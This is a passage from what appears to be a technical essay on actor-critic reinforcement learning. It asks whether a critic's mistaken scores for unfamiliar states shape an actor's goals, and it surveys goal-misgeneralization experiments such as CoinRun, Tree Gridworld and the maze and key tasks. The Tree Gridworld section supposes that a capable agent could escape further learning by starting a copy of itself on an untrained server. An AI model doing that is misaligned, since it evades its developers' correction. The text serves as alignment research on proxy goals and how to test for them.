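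To see how often this happens, Mao and colleagues trained agents on data for the simulated running robot, let each one run for 50,000 steps, and plotted the states it reached alongside 50,000 states from the data. Agents trained with CQL and with TD3+BC, a method that adds imitation to a pathwise update, often reached states outside the data. Many of these states had extremely low values, which the researchers estimated with a separate agent trained in the simulator until it stopped improving.

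So an offline agent can end up in unfamiliar states even when its training discourages unfamiliar actions. But the plots don't show that high scores drew the agents there, because they show how good the states really were, not how highly the agents' own critics would have scored them. A robot could produce points outside the data by skidding off course or by seeking out a place its critic overrates.

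Mao and colleagues' own method, SCAS, trains the actor to get back. It takes a recorded state s, adds random noise to make an unfamiliar state ŝ, and uses a learned model M to predict where the actor's choice would lead. The actor then learns to reduce

exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))) · ‖ M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′ ‖²,

where s′ is the state that followed s in the data. The squared distance rewards the actor for returning to the recorded path. The factor in front gives more weight to steps that led somewhere better. With α = 1, a step from a state worth 5 to one worth 6 counts about 2.7 times as much as a step between states of equal value, and a step down to 4 counts about 0.37 times as much.

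In the plots, the states the SCAS agent reached lay almost entirely within the data. Mao and colleagues prove that, when s and ŝ are the same, this part of the objective favours recorded actions, so the method also discourages untried actions.

SCAS trains the actor in unfamiliar states without using the critic's scores for them. Both V(s) and V(s′) are scores for recorded states, and the distance comes from the model. If noise turned a picture of the stairwell into something like the roof, the actor would learn to get back to the stairwell, regardless of the critic's score for the roof.

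### Changing only the unsupported scores

Some algorithms are harder to classify. The general actor-critic method that Levine and colleagues describe scores newly drawn actions in old states. A DDPG agent that keeps acting also uses untested scores in nearly every update, but it may soon try the actions that score well. We can tell from the update rule that these agents train on untested scores, but not how much those scores change the actor.

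One could measure this by training two copies of an agent from the same starting weights. In one copy, the program would replace a score only if the data contained nothing similar to that state and action. The replacement would be a cautious score, such as the average score of recorded actions in similar states. If the two actors ended up behaving alike, the scores outside the data would have made little difference. BCQ and CQL come close to this test, but BCQ also limits what the agent can do, and CQL also raises the scores of recorded actions.

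The result would depend on what counts as similar, so the experimenters would have to repeat the test with stricter and looser definitions. They would also need several random seeds, because small differences between two runs can grow during training.

Planting an error in the critic would test the roof case more directly. The experimenters would add 4,000 to the critic's output for roof images and see whether the actor became more likely to take the stairs before the robot had ever climbed them. The added error should make no difference with PPO, but it could affect a method that trains on imagined steps as soon as those steps reached the roof.

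## What happens the first time the agent reaches an unfamiliar state

With PPO, the critic's score of 4,000 for the roof starts to affect the actor when the robot first rolls onto it, because the advantage of that step includes the score. The size of the effect depends on how the algorithm estimates the advantage and how the episode ends.

### Two advantages for one action

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is in a familiar state that its critic correctly values at 10. By chance it takes an unusual action, gets no reward and lands in a state it has never seen, which the critic values at 100. It takes one more step, again without reward, and the episode ends.

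The temporal-difference error for the unusual action is

0 + 0.9 × 100 − 10 = +80.

If the algorithm uses the actual return instead of the one-step estimate, the advantage is 0 − 10 = −10. Training makes the action more likely with the one-step estimate and less likely with the actual return. The one-step estimate does not include what happened after the agent reached the unfamiliar state.

The shortfall instead counts against the agent's last action, whose temporal-difference error is 0 − 100 = −100. An actor that learns from one-step errors therefore becomes more likely to enter the new state and less likely to repeat the action it took there, even if every other action would have ended the same way.

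### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually mixes the two estimates. The method comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. They start with estimates that use k steps of real reward and then the critic:

Â⁽ᵏ⁾ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀).

They average these with weights (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The average simplifies to a sum of temporal-difference errors:

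Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

In the example, δ₀ is 80 and δ₁ is −100, so the advantage of the unusual action is

80 + 0.9λ × (−100) = 80 − 90λ.

The advantage estimate is +80 when λ = 0 and −10 when λ = 1. It changes sign at λ = 8/9, and at the common setting of 0.95 it is −5.5. PPO with that setting would therefore discourage the action, but only about half as strongly as it would using the actual return (λ = 1).

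The margin disappears when the critic's error is larger. If neither step brings any reward, the advantage is negative only when

λ > 1 − V(old state) / (γ V(new state)).

Suppose the delivery robot's critic values the top of the stairs at 6 and the roof at 4,000, the discount is 0.99, and the episode ends one step after the robot reaches the roof, with no reward. The step onto the roof then gets a positive advantage unless λ is above about 0.998. At λ = 0.95, the advantage is about +192, even though no state in the building is worth more than 10.5. PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy, but this step would still be among the most strongly encouraged in its batch.

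A longer visit also increases the effect of the critic's error on the advantage. Suppose the agent in the first example takes ten steps in the unfamiliar area before the episode ends, and the critic values every state there at 100. With λ at 0.95, the advantage of the action that led there is then +14.6 instead of −5.5. Every estimate that stops before the end of the episode includes the critic's 100, and a longer visit gives more weight to those estimates.

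Setting λ to 1 would solve this problem, but the agent would need much more data because the actual return is noisy. Schulman and colleagues find that intermediate values work best, and that a λ below 1 does little harm if the critic is reasonably accurate. But a critic that is accurate nearly everywhere the agent goes can still be badly wrong about a state the agent has just reached for the first time.

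### When a time limit ends the episode

Designers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps, to restart the agent somewhere else and give it more varied experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the critic should not treat such a stop as the end of the task. If a walking robot falls over, there is no more reward to come, but if the clock runs out, it could have gone on walking. They therefore use the target

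y = r if the task itself has ended, and y = r + γV(s′) otherwise, including at a time limit.

This works well in ordinary training. Pardo and colleagues used PPO with this change to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that handling time limits the same way greatly reduced the critic's loss and raised the total reward of walking robots by about 10 to 20 per cent.

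This useful correction becomes a problem when the state is unfamiliar. Suppose the time limit stops the first example's episode just as the agent enters the new state. There are no later steps, so every estimate in the average includes the critic's score of 100, and the advantage is +80 for any λ.

| How the episode ends after the agent enters the new state | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
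| After one more step, with no reward | +80 | −5.5 | −10 |
| After ten more steps, with no reward | +80 | +14.6 | −10 |
| At once, by a time limit, and the critic's estimate fills in the rest | +80 | +80 | +80 |
| At once, by a time limit that training treats as the end of the task | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A high λ even makes the time-limit case worse, because it passes credit back to earlier actions. With λ at 0.95, the action just before the unusual one gets 0.855 × 80, or about 68 points, and the action ten steps before the unusual one still gets about 17. Training then makes many of the actions that led to the new state more likely.

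The critic estimates the remaining return when a time limit cuts an episode short, but the cutoff will rarely fall exactly on a first visit. But the critic also does this when a batch of recorded steps ends in the middle of an episode, which happens in many PPO programs.

Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions. They recommend exploring enough to get them, for example by starting episodes in many different places. They also suggest a safer way to use the same idea, by deliberately stopping an episode when the agent enters a familiar state, where the critic's estimate is based on plenty of data.

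It can be hard to find out how a given agent handles time limits. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that this detail is often overlooked or left undocumented, although it affects the final policy. In the example, the handling of time limits determines whether the figure is +80 or −10.

### How visits correct the critic

The first visit also gives the critic its first evidence about the new state. Most of the correction comes from real rewards and episode endings. If the critic's estimate starts at 100 and each update moves it a tenth of the way to its target, then an episode that ends without reward sets the target to 0 and lowers the estimate to 90. If the agent instead moves, without reward, to another unfamiliar state that the critic also scores at 100, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the target 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the estimate falls only to 99.

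PPO normally computes the advantages for a batch before it trains the critic on it, so this correction affects the advantages only on later visits. Suppose the agent learns from one-step errors, each visit ends after one step without reward, and the old state's value stays at 10 because the agent usually takes other actions there. The advantage of entering the new state is then +80 on the first visit, +71 on the second and +63 on the third, and it becomes negative on the 22nd. If every visit moved the actor in proportion to the advantage, the actor would be back where it started after about 90 visits.

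Real critics can learn faster, since they often take many gradient steps on each batch and an error of 100 produces a large gradient. An agent with a replay buffer also recomputes the target each time it reuses an old step, so its record of the first visit stops favouring the new state once the critic has improved.

If the new state does lead to reward, the critic's estimate settles near the true value. For instance, if people on the roof accepted parcels, the robot would be right to go there sometimes, and the visit would have taught it something useful even though the critic's score of 4,000 was wrong.

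### Scores that are too low

If the critic scores a state so low that the agent avoids it, the agent doesn't collect the data that would correct the score. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for actions and calls it pessimistic underexploration.

SAC and TD3 guard against overestimation by using the lower of two critics' scores. If that lower score has a false peak at some action, the actor moves towards the peak and its choices become less varied. It then rarely tries the more distant actions whose results would correct the critics' error. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the lower score and the actor's choices in six states from training runs with a simulated four-legged robot, and one of the plots shows this happening.

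In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) trained SAC on simulated movement tasks with actors of different sizes, the smallest of which had 1 per cent of the usual number of weights. The smaller actors performed worse and made less varied choices, and their critics gave lower values to the same test data.

A small network may be unable to represent good behaviour, so Mastikhina and colleagues also swapped the data. A full-sized actor trained on a smaller actor's data performed worse the smaller that actor was. The smallest actor generally improved as it received more of a full-sized actor's data, at least on the tasks where it had done badly. The data therefore accounted for a good part of the small actors' poor performance.

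Replacing the lower of the two critics' scores with the average or the higher one often improved the small actors considerably. On one hopping task, a small actor trained this way did better than a full-sized actor trained with the usual lower score. It is less certain that low scores caused the poor data, because several other changes, including layer normalization, also raised the critics' scores but did little for performance. The effects were weaker when the agents worked from images.

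Using the higher score raises the critic's estimates in general, rather than overrating one strange state by a factor of 400, so the experiments do not test how an error of that kind changes the data. They do show that an agent with a more cautious critic may collect less useful experience.

### Optimism on purpose

Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), the method that Ciosek and colleagues propose, deliberately tries actions that might be better than they seem. It measures uncertainty by how much the two critics disagree and adds it to their average:

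Q_UB = μ_Q + β σ_Q.

Here μ_Q is the average of the two scores, σ_Q is half the gap between them, and β sets the degree of optimism. Suppose the critics score one action at 7 and 3, and another at 5 and 5. The usual rule takes the lower score, so the second action ranks higher, by 5 to 3. With β = 1, Q_UB is the higher score, so the first action ranks higher, by 7 to 5. Ciosek and colleagues used a β of 4.66 in their main experiments, which would score the first action at about 14.

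The actor normally draws its actions from a bell curve around a mean μ_T, with covariance Σ. OAC keeps the shape of the curve but moves its centre to

μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) · Σg / √(gᵀΣg),

where g is the slope of Q_UB at μ_T and δ limits how different the two curves may be. If there is only one joint to control, the centre moves √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction in which Q_UB rises. An ordinary bell curve tries both directions equally often, although earlier versions of the policy have usually explored one of them already.

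OAC uses the optimistic score, Q_UB, only to choose which actions to try, and still updates the actor and the critics with a cautious score. A high Q_UB can therefore get an action tried without giving it the kind of credit the unusual action received in the first example. What the agent learns from trying the action depends mostly on the result.

On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of the five tasks, OAC reached an average return of 5,033 ± 147, compared with 4,586 ± 117 for SAC. The gains on the other tasks were smaller or absent, and on one the results varied too much to tell whether OAC helped. When Ciosek and colleagues kept the shifted centre but followed the slope of the cautious score instead, performance on the humanoid fell, which supports their claim that the optimism itself was useful.

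*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead proposes training the actor itself on an optimistic score early on. The actor learns to prefer actions with uncertain outcomes, which are probably worse but give the critic more information. The optimism fades as training goes on. This method relies more on later experience to undo mistakes, because the actor learns the preference instead of only acting on it for a while.

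Both methods rely on the agent being able to continue after a bad trial. Ciosek and colleagues limit the shift partly to make catastrophically bad actions less likely. In a simulator, such an action ends the episode, but in a real building it might leave the robot unable to start another.

### What stops the correction

The critic cannot improve once its weights are fixed. After designers stop training the delivery robot, a visit to the roof doesn't strengthen the actor's habit of going there or lower the critic's score for the roof, so the actor keeps whatever habits it already has.

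An agent with fixed weights may fail to change its behaviour even when it can observe its rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that remain capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. One of them had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. In later tests, the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent kept following the bot and collecting penalties, even though it received its past rewards as an input.

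Correction also fails if the agent is still learning but gets no reward signal. Suppose scanners at the office doors register the robot's deliveries, but the roof has no scanner. If the software records a missing signal as a reward of 0, the critic's score for the roof will fall, but it would fall even if people there were accepting parcels. If the software discards steps without a signal, the score stays at 4,000.

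The remaining problem is an outcome that the agent can't reverse. The critic may learn the correct value, but too late to help.

### Learning throughout deployment

It may seem that an agent that never stops learning would avoid most of these problems. Shah and colleagues tested such an agent in Tree Gridworld, a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. When there are fewer than ten trees, a new one appears with probability

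r = max( r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10) ),

where n is the number of trees left, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is 0.000001. With nine trees standing, the probability is about 0.29. With one tree it is about 0.09, and with none it is one in a million. The best policy is to leave enough trees standing for new ones to keep appearing quickly.

The agent learned in 256 copies of the grid at once, with no separate test phase and no resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grids stayed nearly full. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose. Then it cut down every tree in most of the grids and got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees recovered. By the end it rarely chopped when there were six or fewer trees, and most grids kept between six and nine.

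The reward was correct throughout, and the agent never stopped learning. But until shortly before the collapse, it had been so bad at chopping that chopping faster had always increased its reward. Its experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably", and it had never seen a grid it had stripped bare. Shah and colleagues therefore treat everything an agent has experienced so far as its training data and its present situation as a test. An agent that keeps learning still faces new tests, including ones that can arise because it has become more skilled.

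In this case the agent recovered because r_min was slightly above zero. When Shah and colleagues set it to exactly zero, the agent again cut down all the trees, and none ever grew back. With nothing left to chop, a better policy would have earned no more than a bad one. A more capable agent could also end its own learning, for example by starting a copy of itself on a server where no training takes place.

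Shah and colleagues did not report how the agent's critic scored an empty grid, so the collapse is not evidence that a high score led the agent there. The agent's habit of chopping was enough to cause it. The experiment bears on whether experience will correct an agent's mistakes, in either the critic or the actor. That depends on how much damage the agent can do before it learns better.

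## What actors and critics learned from the same training levels

In the blue-diamond argument, the critic overrates something the agent meets in training, and the actor comes to prefer it. To test whether actors take on their critics' preferences, researchers need a situation in which following the critic's scores and following the actor's habits lead to different behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues created one in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

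The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode, and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

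Other groups have reproduced this behaviour. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that switched at random between three ways of moving right collected the coin in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins by accident. Shah and colleagues also found that agents typically ran past the coin. These replications cover the agent's behaviour, and the evidence about its critic still seems to come from one group.

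### The critic's highest score

Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's scores over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The scores were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they calculated how strongly each pixel affected the score, they found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although the coin may have had some influence.

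An earlier analysis was less conclusive. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) examined another group's CoinRun agent with that group's visualization tools. The coin seemed to raise the critic's score in ordinary levels, but generally not in levels where they had moved it. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the ordinary and modified levels came from slightly different versions of the game. The tools had also used the modified levels to choose which internal features to display, so they could have missed a feature that responded to coins. The averages over 950 images don't depend on these tools.

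At that stage, jbkjr and Langosco thought that the actor and the critic both favoured the end of the level over the coin. A further test showed that the two differed. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. In a typical episode, the critic's score peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. An actor that sought the highest score would have stopped just before the wall or come back.

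If the episodes were independent, a result of 114 out of 114 would give 95 per cent confidence that this agent stops or turns back less than 3 per cent of the time. But the episodes appear to come from a single trained agent, so they don't show how often training would produce a similar agent.

The actor and the critic shared most of their network. According to the appendix, each was a small network on top of a common one that processed the image. Both could use the same features, yet they came to favour different things. Both also ignored the coin, but the actor may not have learned this from the critic, because they had the same training data and features.

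### Why the actor kept going

A corridor with numbered squares shows how this can happen. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it enters square 10, which ends the episode, and the discount is 0.9. If it always moves right, the correct value of square x is

V(x) = 0.9⁹⁻ˣ,

which is 1 in square 9, 0.9 in square 8 and about 0.39 in square 0. Moving right has an advantage of 0, because that is what the agent already does. Moving left has an advantage of

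0.9 V(x − 1) − V(x) = −0.19 V(x).

Moving right is therefore the better action in every square, and an actor can learn this with a single weight that sets the probability of moving right. The critic has to learn more, because its score must depend on the distance to the end. If it estimates that distance from the wall's appearance, its score will be highest near the wall.

If someone removes the reward and extends the corridor to square 15, the actor keeps moving right. Training never discouraged it from moving past square 10, because every successful episode ended there.

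Langosco and colleagues describe what the actor learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", which suggests that the critic learned a flawed goal and the actor then learned a flawed copy of it. This explanation is unnecessary for the corridor example, where the critic's scores are correct throughout training and the actor learns to move right because that brings the reward.

The wall test supports the view that an actor ignores high scores it never received in training. It provides much less evidence about the blue-diamond argument, in which the critic is wrong about something the agent encounters while it is still learning. In CoinRun, the wall always had a coin next to it during training, so a high score there was correct. The score became wrong only when the researchers moved the coin, after the actor had stopped learning.

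The result doesn't make the agent safer either. The actor didn't go to the wall that the critic valued, but it didn't go for the coin either. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. Correcting the critic's scores for unfamiliar states would not be enough to correct the behaviour of this kind of agent.

### Whether a prediction is a preference

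A state-value critic predicts how much reward the current actor will collect. If the critic gives high scores at the wall while the actor goes right, those scores may be accurate predictions rather than a preference for the wall.

Suppose a coin worth 10 sits on a ledge halfway through a level, and the actor runs past nine out of ten such coins. Ignoring the discount, the correct value of that state is about 1. A critic that gave it a score of 10 would be predicting badly, even though it might seem to value coins. A critic that barely responds to the coin is nearly right about this actor. Its main mistake is the high score it gives at the end of the level, where there is no longer a coin and the agent will get nothing.

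The critic's score is more like a preference when the agent uses it to choose actions, as a Q-learning agent does. The CoinRun agent doesn't, as jbkjr and Langosco note, so its actor can take actions that the critic scores as worse. In such an agent, the "critic's goal" is only shorthand for the place where the critic's predictions are highest.

### Data in which two goals coincide

Suppose one designer wants the CoinRun agent to collect coins and another wants it to reach the end of the level. Both put the coin at the end and give a reward of 10 there. If they use the same program and the same random numbers, they will get identical agents. When the coin is moved, at least one of them will have an agent that doesn't do what they wanted. The training rewards can't distinguish between the two goals, just as the data for the two-weight critic couldn't distinguish between money and finished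 tasks.

When two goals call for the same actions in every training level, which one the agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy, a goal correlated with the intended one in training, if it is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goal from their behaviour. If the person has never been in a situation where two goals call for different actions, the program can't determine which goal they have.

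Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm, ACE, compared images from training with unlabelled images from levels with moved coins. It proposed two reward functions that fitted the training data, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could supply the missing information by choosing between them after seeing an example of each. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level with the coin function as its reward, and then collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. This result is hard to check because ACE is proprietary. The agent had also practised on the new kind of level, which the ordinary agent had never seen.

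Training can also include levels where the goals differ. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often. A commenter on the 2021 post estimated from the chart that this cut the failures to about a third. More random placement helped further, though the commenter noticed that agents died or got stuck more often.

In a second game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse kept running to that corner when Langosco and colleagues put the cheese somewhere else. They also trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions helped, but the agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

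In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough to make a large difference, while in the maze the cheese could be away from the corner in most levels and the agent still went there. One likely reason is that pursuing the wrong goal loses less reward in the maze. A mouse that runs to the corner first is already close to the cheese, and with the discount of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, finding it ten steps late reduces the reward by only 1 per cent. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may lose the whole reward. Armstrong and colleagues show one that kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. This would also explain why Shah and colleagues needed only a modest spread of positions in CoinRun. When the coins in training lay anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find them anywhere.

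*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined such a maze agent and found that several channels about halfway through its network tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from another maze, the agent behaved as if the cheese were where it had been in that maze. The agent went to that position if it was near the usual training location and ignored it if it was far away. The actor therefore had its own representation of a goal and used it only in certain situations, much as shard theory would predict.

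### Keys and chests

The two goals don't have to coincide perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tasks, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but only opening chests brings reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

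The critic may have contributed to this. If every key soon leads to an opened chest worth 1, an accurate critic's score rises by nearly 1 when the agent picks up a key. The actor then gets credit for the key before any reward arrives. With ten keys and three chests, the fourth key is worth nothing, but an actor that has learned to collect keys will still go after it. In the blue-diamond argument, a preference passes from the critic to the actor in the same way, but here the critic's scores were correct in training. The actual returns would also have favoured picking up keys, so an agent without a critic might have learned the same habit more slowly.

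### How many levels it takes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives a general reason why a few levels that separate the goals may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible, or 0.02 if the goals conflict in 2% of levels. If training can end with any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with this one. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

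They tested this with PPO in three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that usually lay in a corner, and in another the cheese usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training needed the goals to differ in about 10 per cent of levels in the corner and keys tasks, but in only about 1 per cent in the dish task. The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

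Their alternative is to choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

Here θ is the level. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Ideally, training ends with a policy whose regret is at most ε in every level. Its average regret in deployment is then at most ε for any mixture of these levels.

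In practice, this worked well but not always. When 1 per cent of levels in the corner task distinguished the goals, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese, while ordinary training did not. The strongest method, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible return in each, succeeded in all three tasks even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

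A method that has to estimate the best possible return can misjudge regret. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If the method takes 1 as the best possible return, it estimates the regret as 0 when it is really 2, and the adversary drops a level the agent needs. In the keys task, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training for a similar reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the critic's predictions might improve the estimates. The critic's errors would then also affect the actor by influencing which levels it trains on.

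All of this assumes that the training environment can produce levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. For the delivery robot, someone would have to think of the roof, or something like it, and be able to train the robot there.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Colour, like position, can coincide with a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to it. The agent seemed to have learned the colour rather than the shape.

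In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result with over 1,000 agents. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects and simplified the maze, but most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels.

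The agents' choices differed largely because of how a computer stores colour. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. An agent that uses the red channel can't see a green line properly and goes for the gem. An agent that uses the green channel sees both objects and may then prefer the one with the right shape. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary, and a measure of channel use accounted for a little over half of the variation in one of the colour-against-shape choices (R² = 0.56).

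The seed occasionally produced an agent with unusual preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, although it was as capable as the others. The wall test appears to have used a single trained agent, so it can't rule out exceptions like this.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in a different maze, where agents tended to follow shape more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or one object and then another, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, which included colours and shapes that none of the agents had trained on. They gave every object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which object of a new pair the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. The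 actors therefore had fairly consistent preferences among unfamiliar choices, even though training never required any.

Brown and Young explain these preferences with a small model in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed total, and some features gain value faster than others. Suppose the total is 4, all values start at 0, and shape gains value four times as fast as colour. An agent trained on a red cross ends with a value of 0.8 for red and 3.2 for crosses. Given a red ring and a blue cross, it chooses the cross e²·⁴, or about 11, times as often as the ring. If colour and shape gained value equally fast, the same training data would give it no preference.

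The model also shows why early goals persist. If the agent next trains on a blue cross, the object's value is already 3.2 and has to rise by only 0.8. Blue gets a fifth of that increase, 0.16, instead of the 0.8 it would have got if training had started with the blue cross. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their agents, where values from the first stage survived the second and a familiar feature slowed the learning of a new one.

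The model contains no critic, but it predicted the agents' preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. This shows that much of an actor's behaviour outside training can be predicted from the goals it trained on and how fast it learned their features. The critics may still have had an effect, since every agent trained with PPO, which uses a critic. Brown and Young used only one seed for each agent, so they couldn't measure the kind of variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

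### Separate networks

Actors and critics may also learn different things because they need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only has to know whether the current part is defective, but to predict its future reward, it also has to know how many parts are left.

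When the actor and critic share a network, training either one can interfere with the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that if the critic's training dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions. The critic can therefore affect the actor through the shared features as well as through the advantage. Langosco and colleagues' agents used this kind of shared network.

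Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate networks in Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Compared with the shared features under PPO, the separate critic's features held 35 per cent more information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate actor's held 20 per cent less. The actor's features held 23 per cent more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's held 48 per cent less. Separate networks also performed better than a shared network, even one with four times as many weights.

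The separate actor's features held 37 per cent more information about state values than the shared features, although the actor was not trained to predict values. This seemed to suggest that the critic influenced what the actor learned. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have learned from the advantages to extract the same information as the critic, or the critic might have influenced where the agent went, so that the images themselves contained more information about value.

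To distinguish these, they divided the value information in the actor's features by the amount available in the images. Suppose the images contain 10 units of information and the actor extracts 4. If the images later contain 15 units and the actor extracts 6, the actor has more information but is no better at extracting it, because the share is still 40%. The measured share did not change significantly, which favours the second explanation, at least for PPO. The critic's influence on the data also generally made performance worse.

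This is some evidence that the actor doesn't absorb a copy of the critic. But an actor can prefer blue diamonds without being able to predict their value, so it could still inherit a preference that this measurement would miss.

*WCM* (2026) reports a contrasting result in larger agents called vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the critic's output with 0 for every input. Among agents that performed similarly in familiar conditions, those trained without a real critic did better in unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that the critic may have overfitted to its training data. If so, its flaws affected how well the actor generalized. But the experiment measured task success, so it doesn't show that any actor pursued something its critic had overrated.

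### A test for larger agents

Researchers have also begun to measure the errors that language models' critics make outside the training data. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a critic that generates text with a conventional one on mathematical problems. The text-generating critic was modestly more accurate on problems like those in training, and its mean squared error was less than half the conventional critic's on problems from AIME24, a harder competition. The conventional critic also became less reliable as the actor changed during training. However, natural errors like these are hard to use to test what an actor learns from its critic, because the actor may make the same mistakes on its own.

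A better test would plant an error like the one proposed for the roof, but in something the agent often encounters in training. For example, a coding agent might be able to save a log file with a single command, with no effect on its reward. Whenever a log exists, the experimenters would add a bonus b to the critic's output, but only when calculating the advantage. The critic isn't trained on the bonus, so it can't unlearn it, and the bonus can't reach the actor through shared features.

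With generalized advantage estimation, the bonus changes the advantage of an action by

−b f(s₀) + γ(1 − λ) b [ f(s₁) + γλ f(s₂) + (γλ)² f(s₃) + … ],

where f(s) is 1 if a log exists in state s and 0 otherwise. The first term is the same for every action and cancels on average. The rest favours actions that lead to a log. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, a log that lasts for one step adds about 0.05b, and one that lasts for the rest of a long episode adds about 0.83b. With λ at 1, the bonus has no effect on average, which makes that setting a useful control.

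After training, the experimenters would remove the command. The agent could then create a log only by writing a small program, which would hurt its performance on the task. They would compare it with agents that had no bonus, a negative bonus or a real reward for logs. If the agent tries the old command and then gets on with its task, it has picked up a habit from the critic's error. If it writes the program more often than the agents with no bonus, it has learned to bring about what the critic overrated by a means it never used in training, which is the coding equivalent of painting a diamond blue.

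The experimenters would have to repeat all this with many seeds, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider infeasible for the largest models. If one training run in 500 produced an agent that pursued the planted error, ten runs would have only a 2 per cent chance of producing one.

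## Agents that search for high scores

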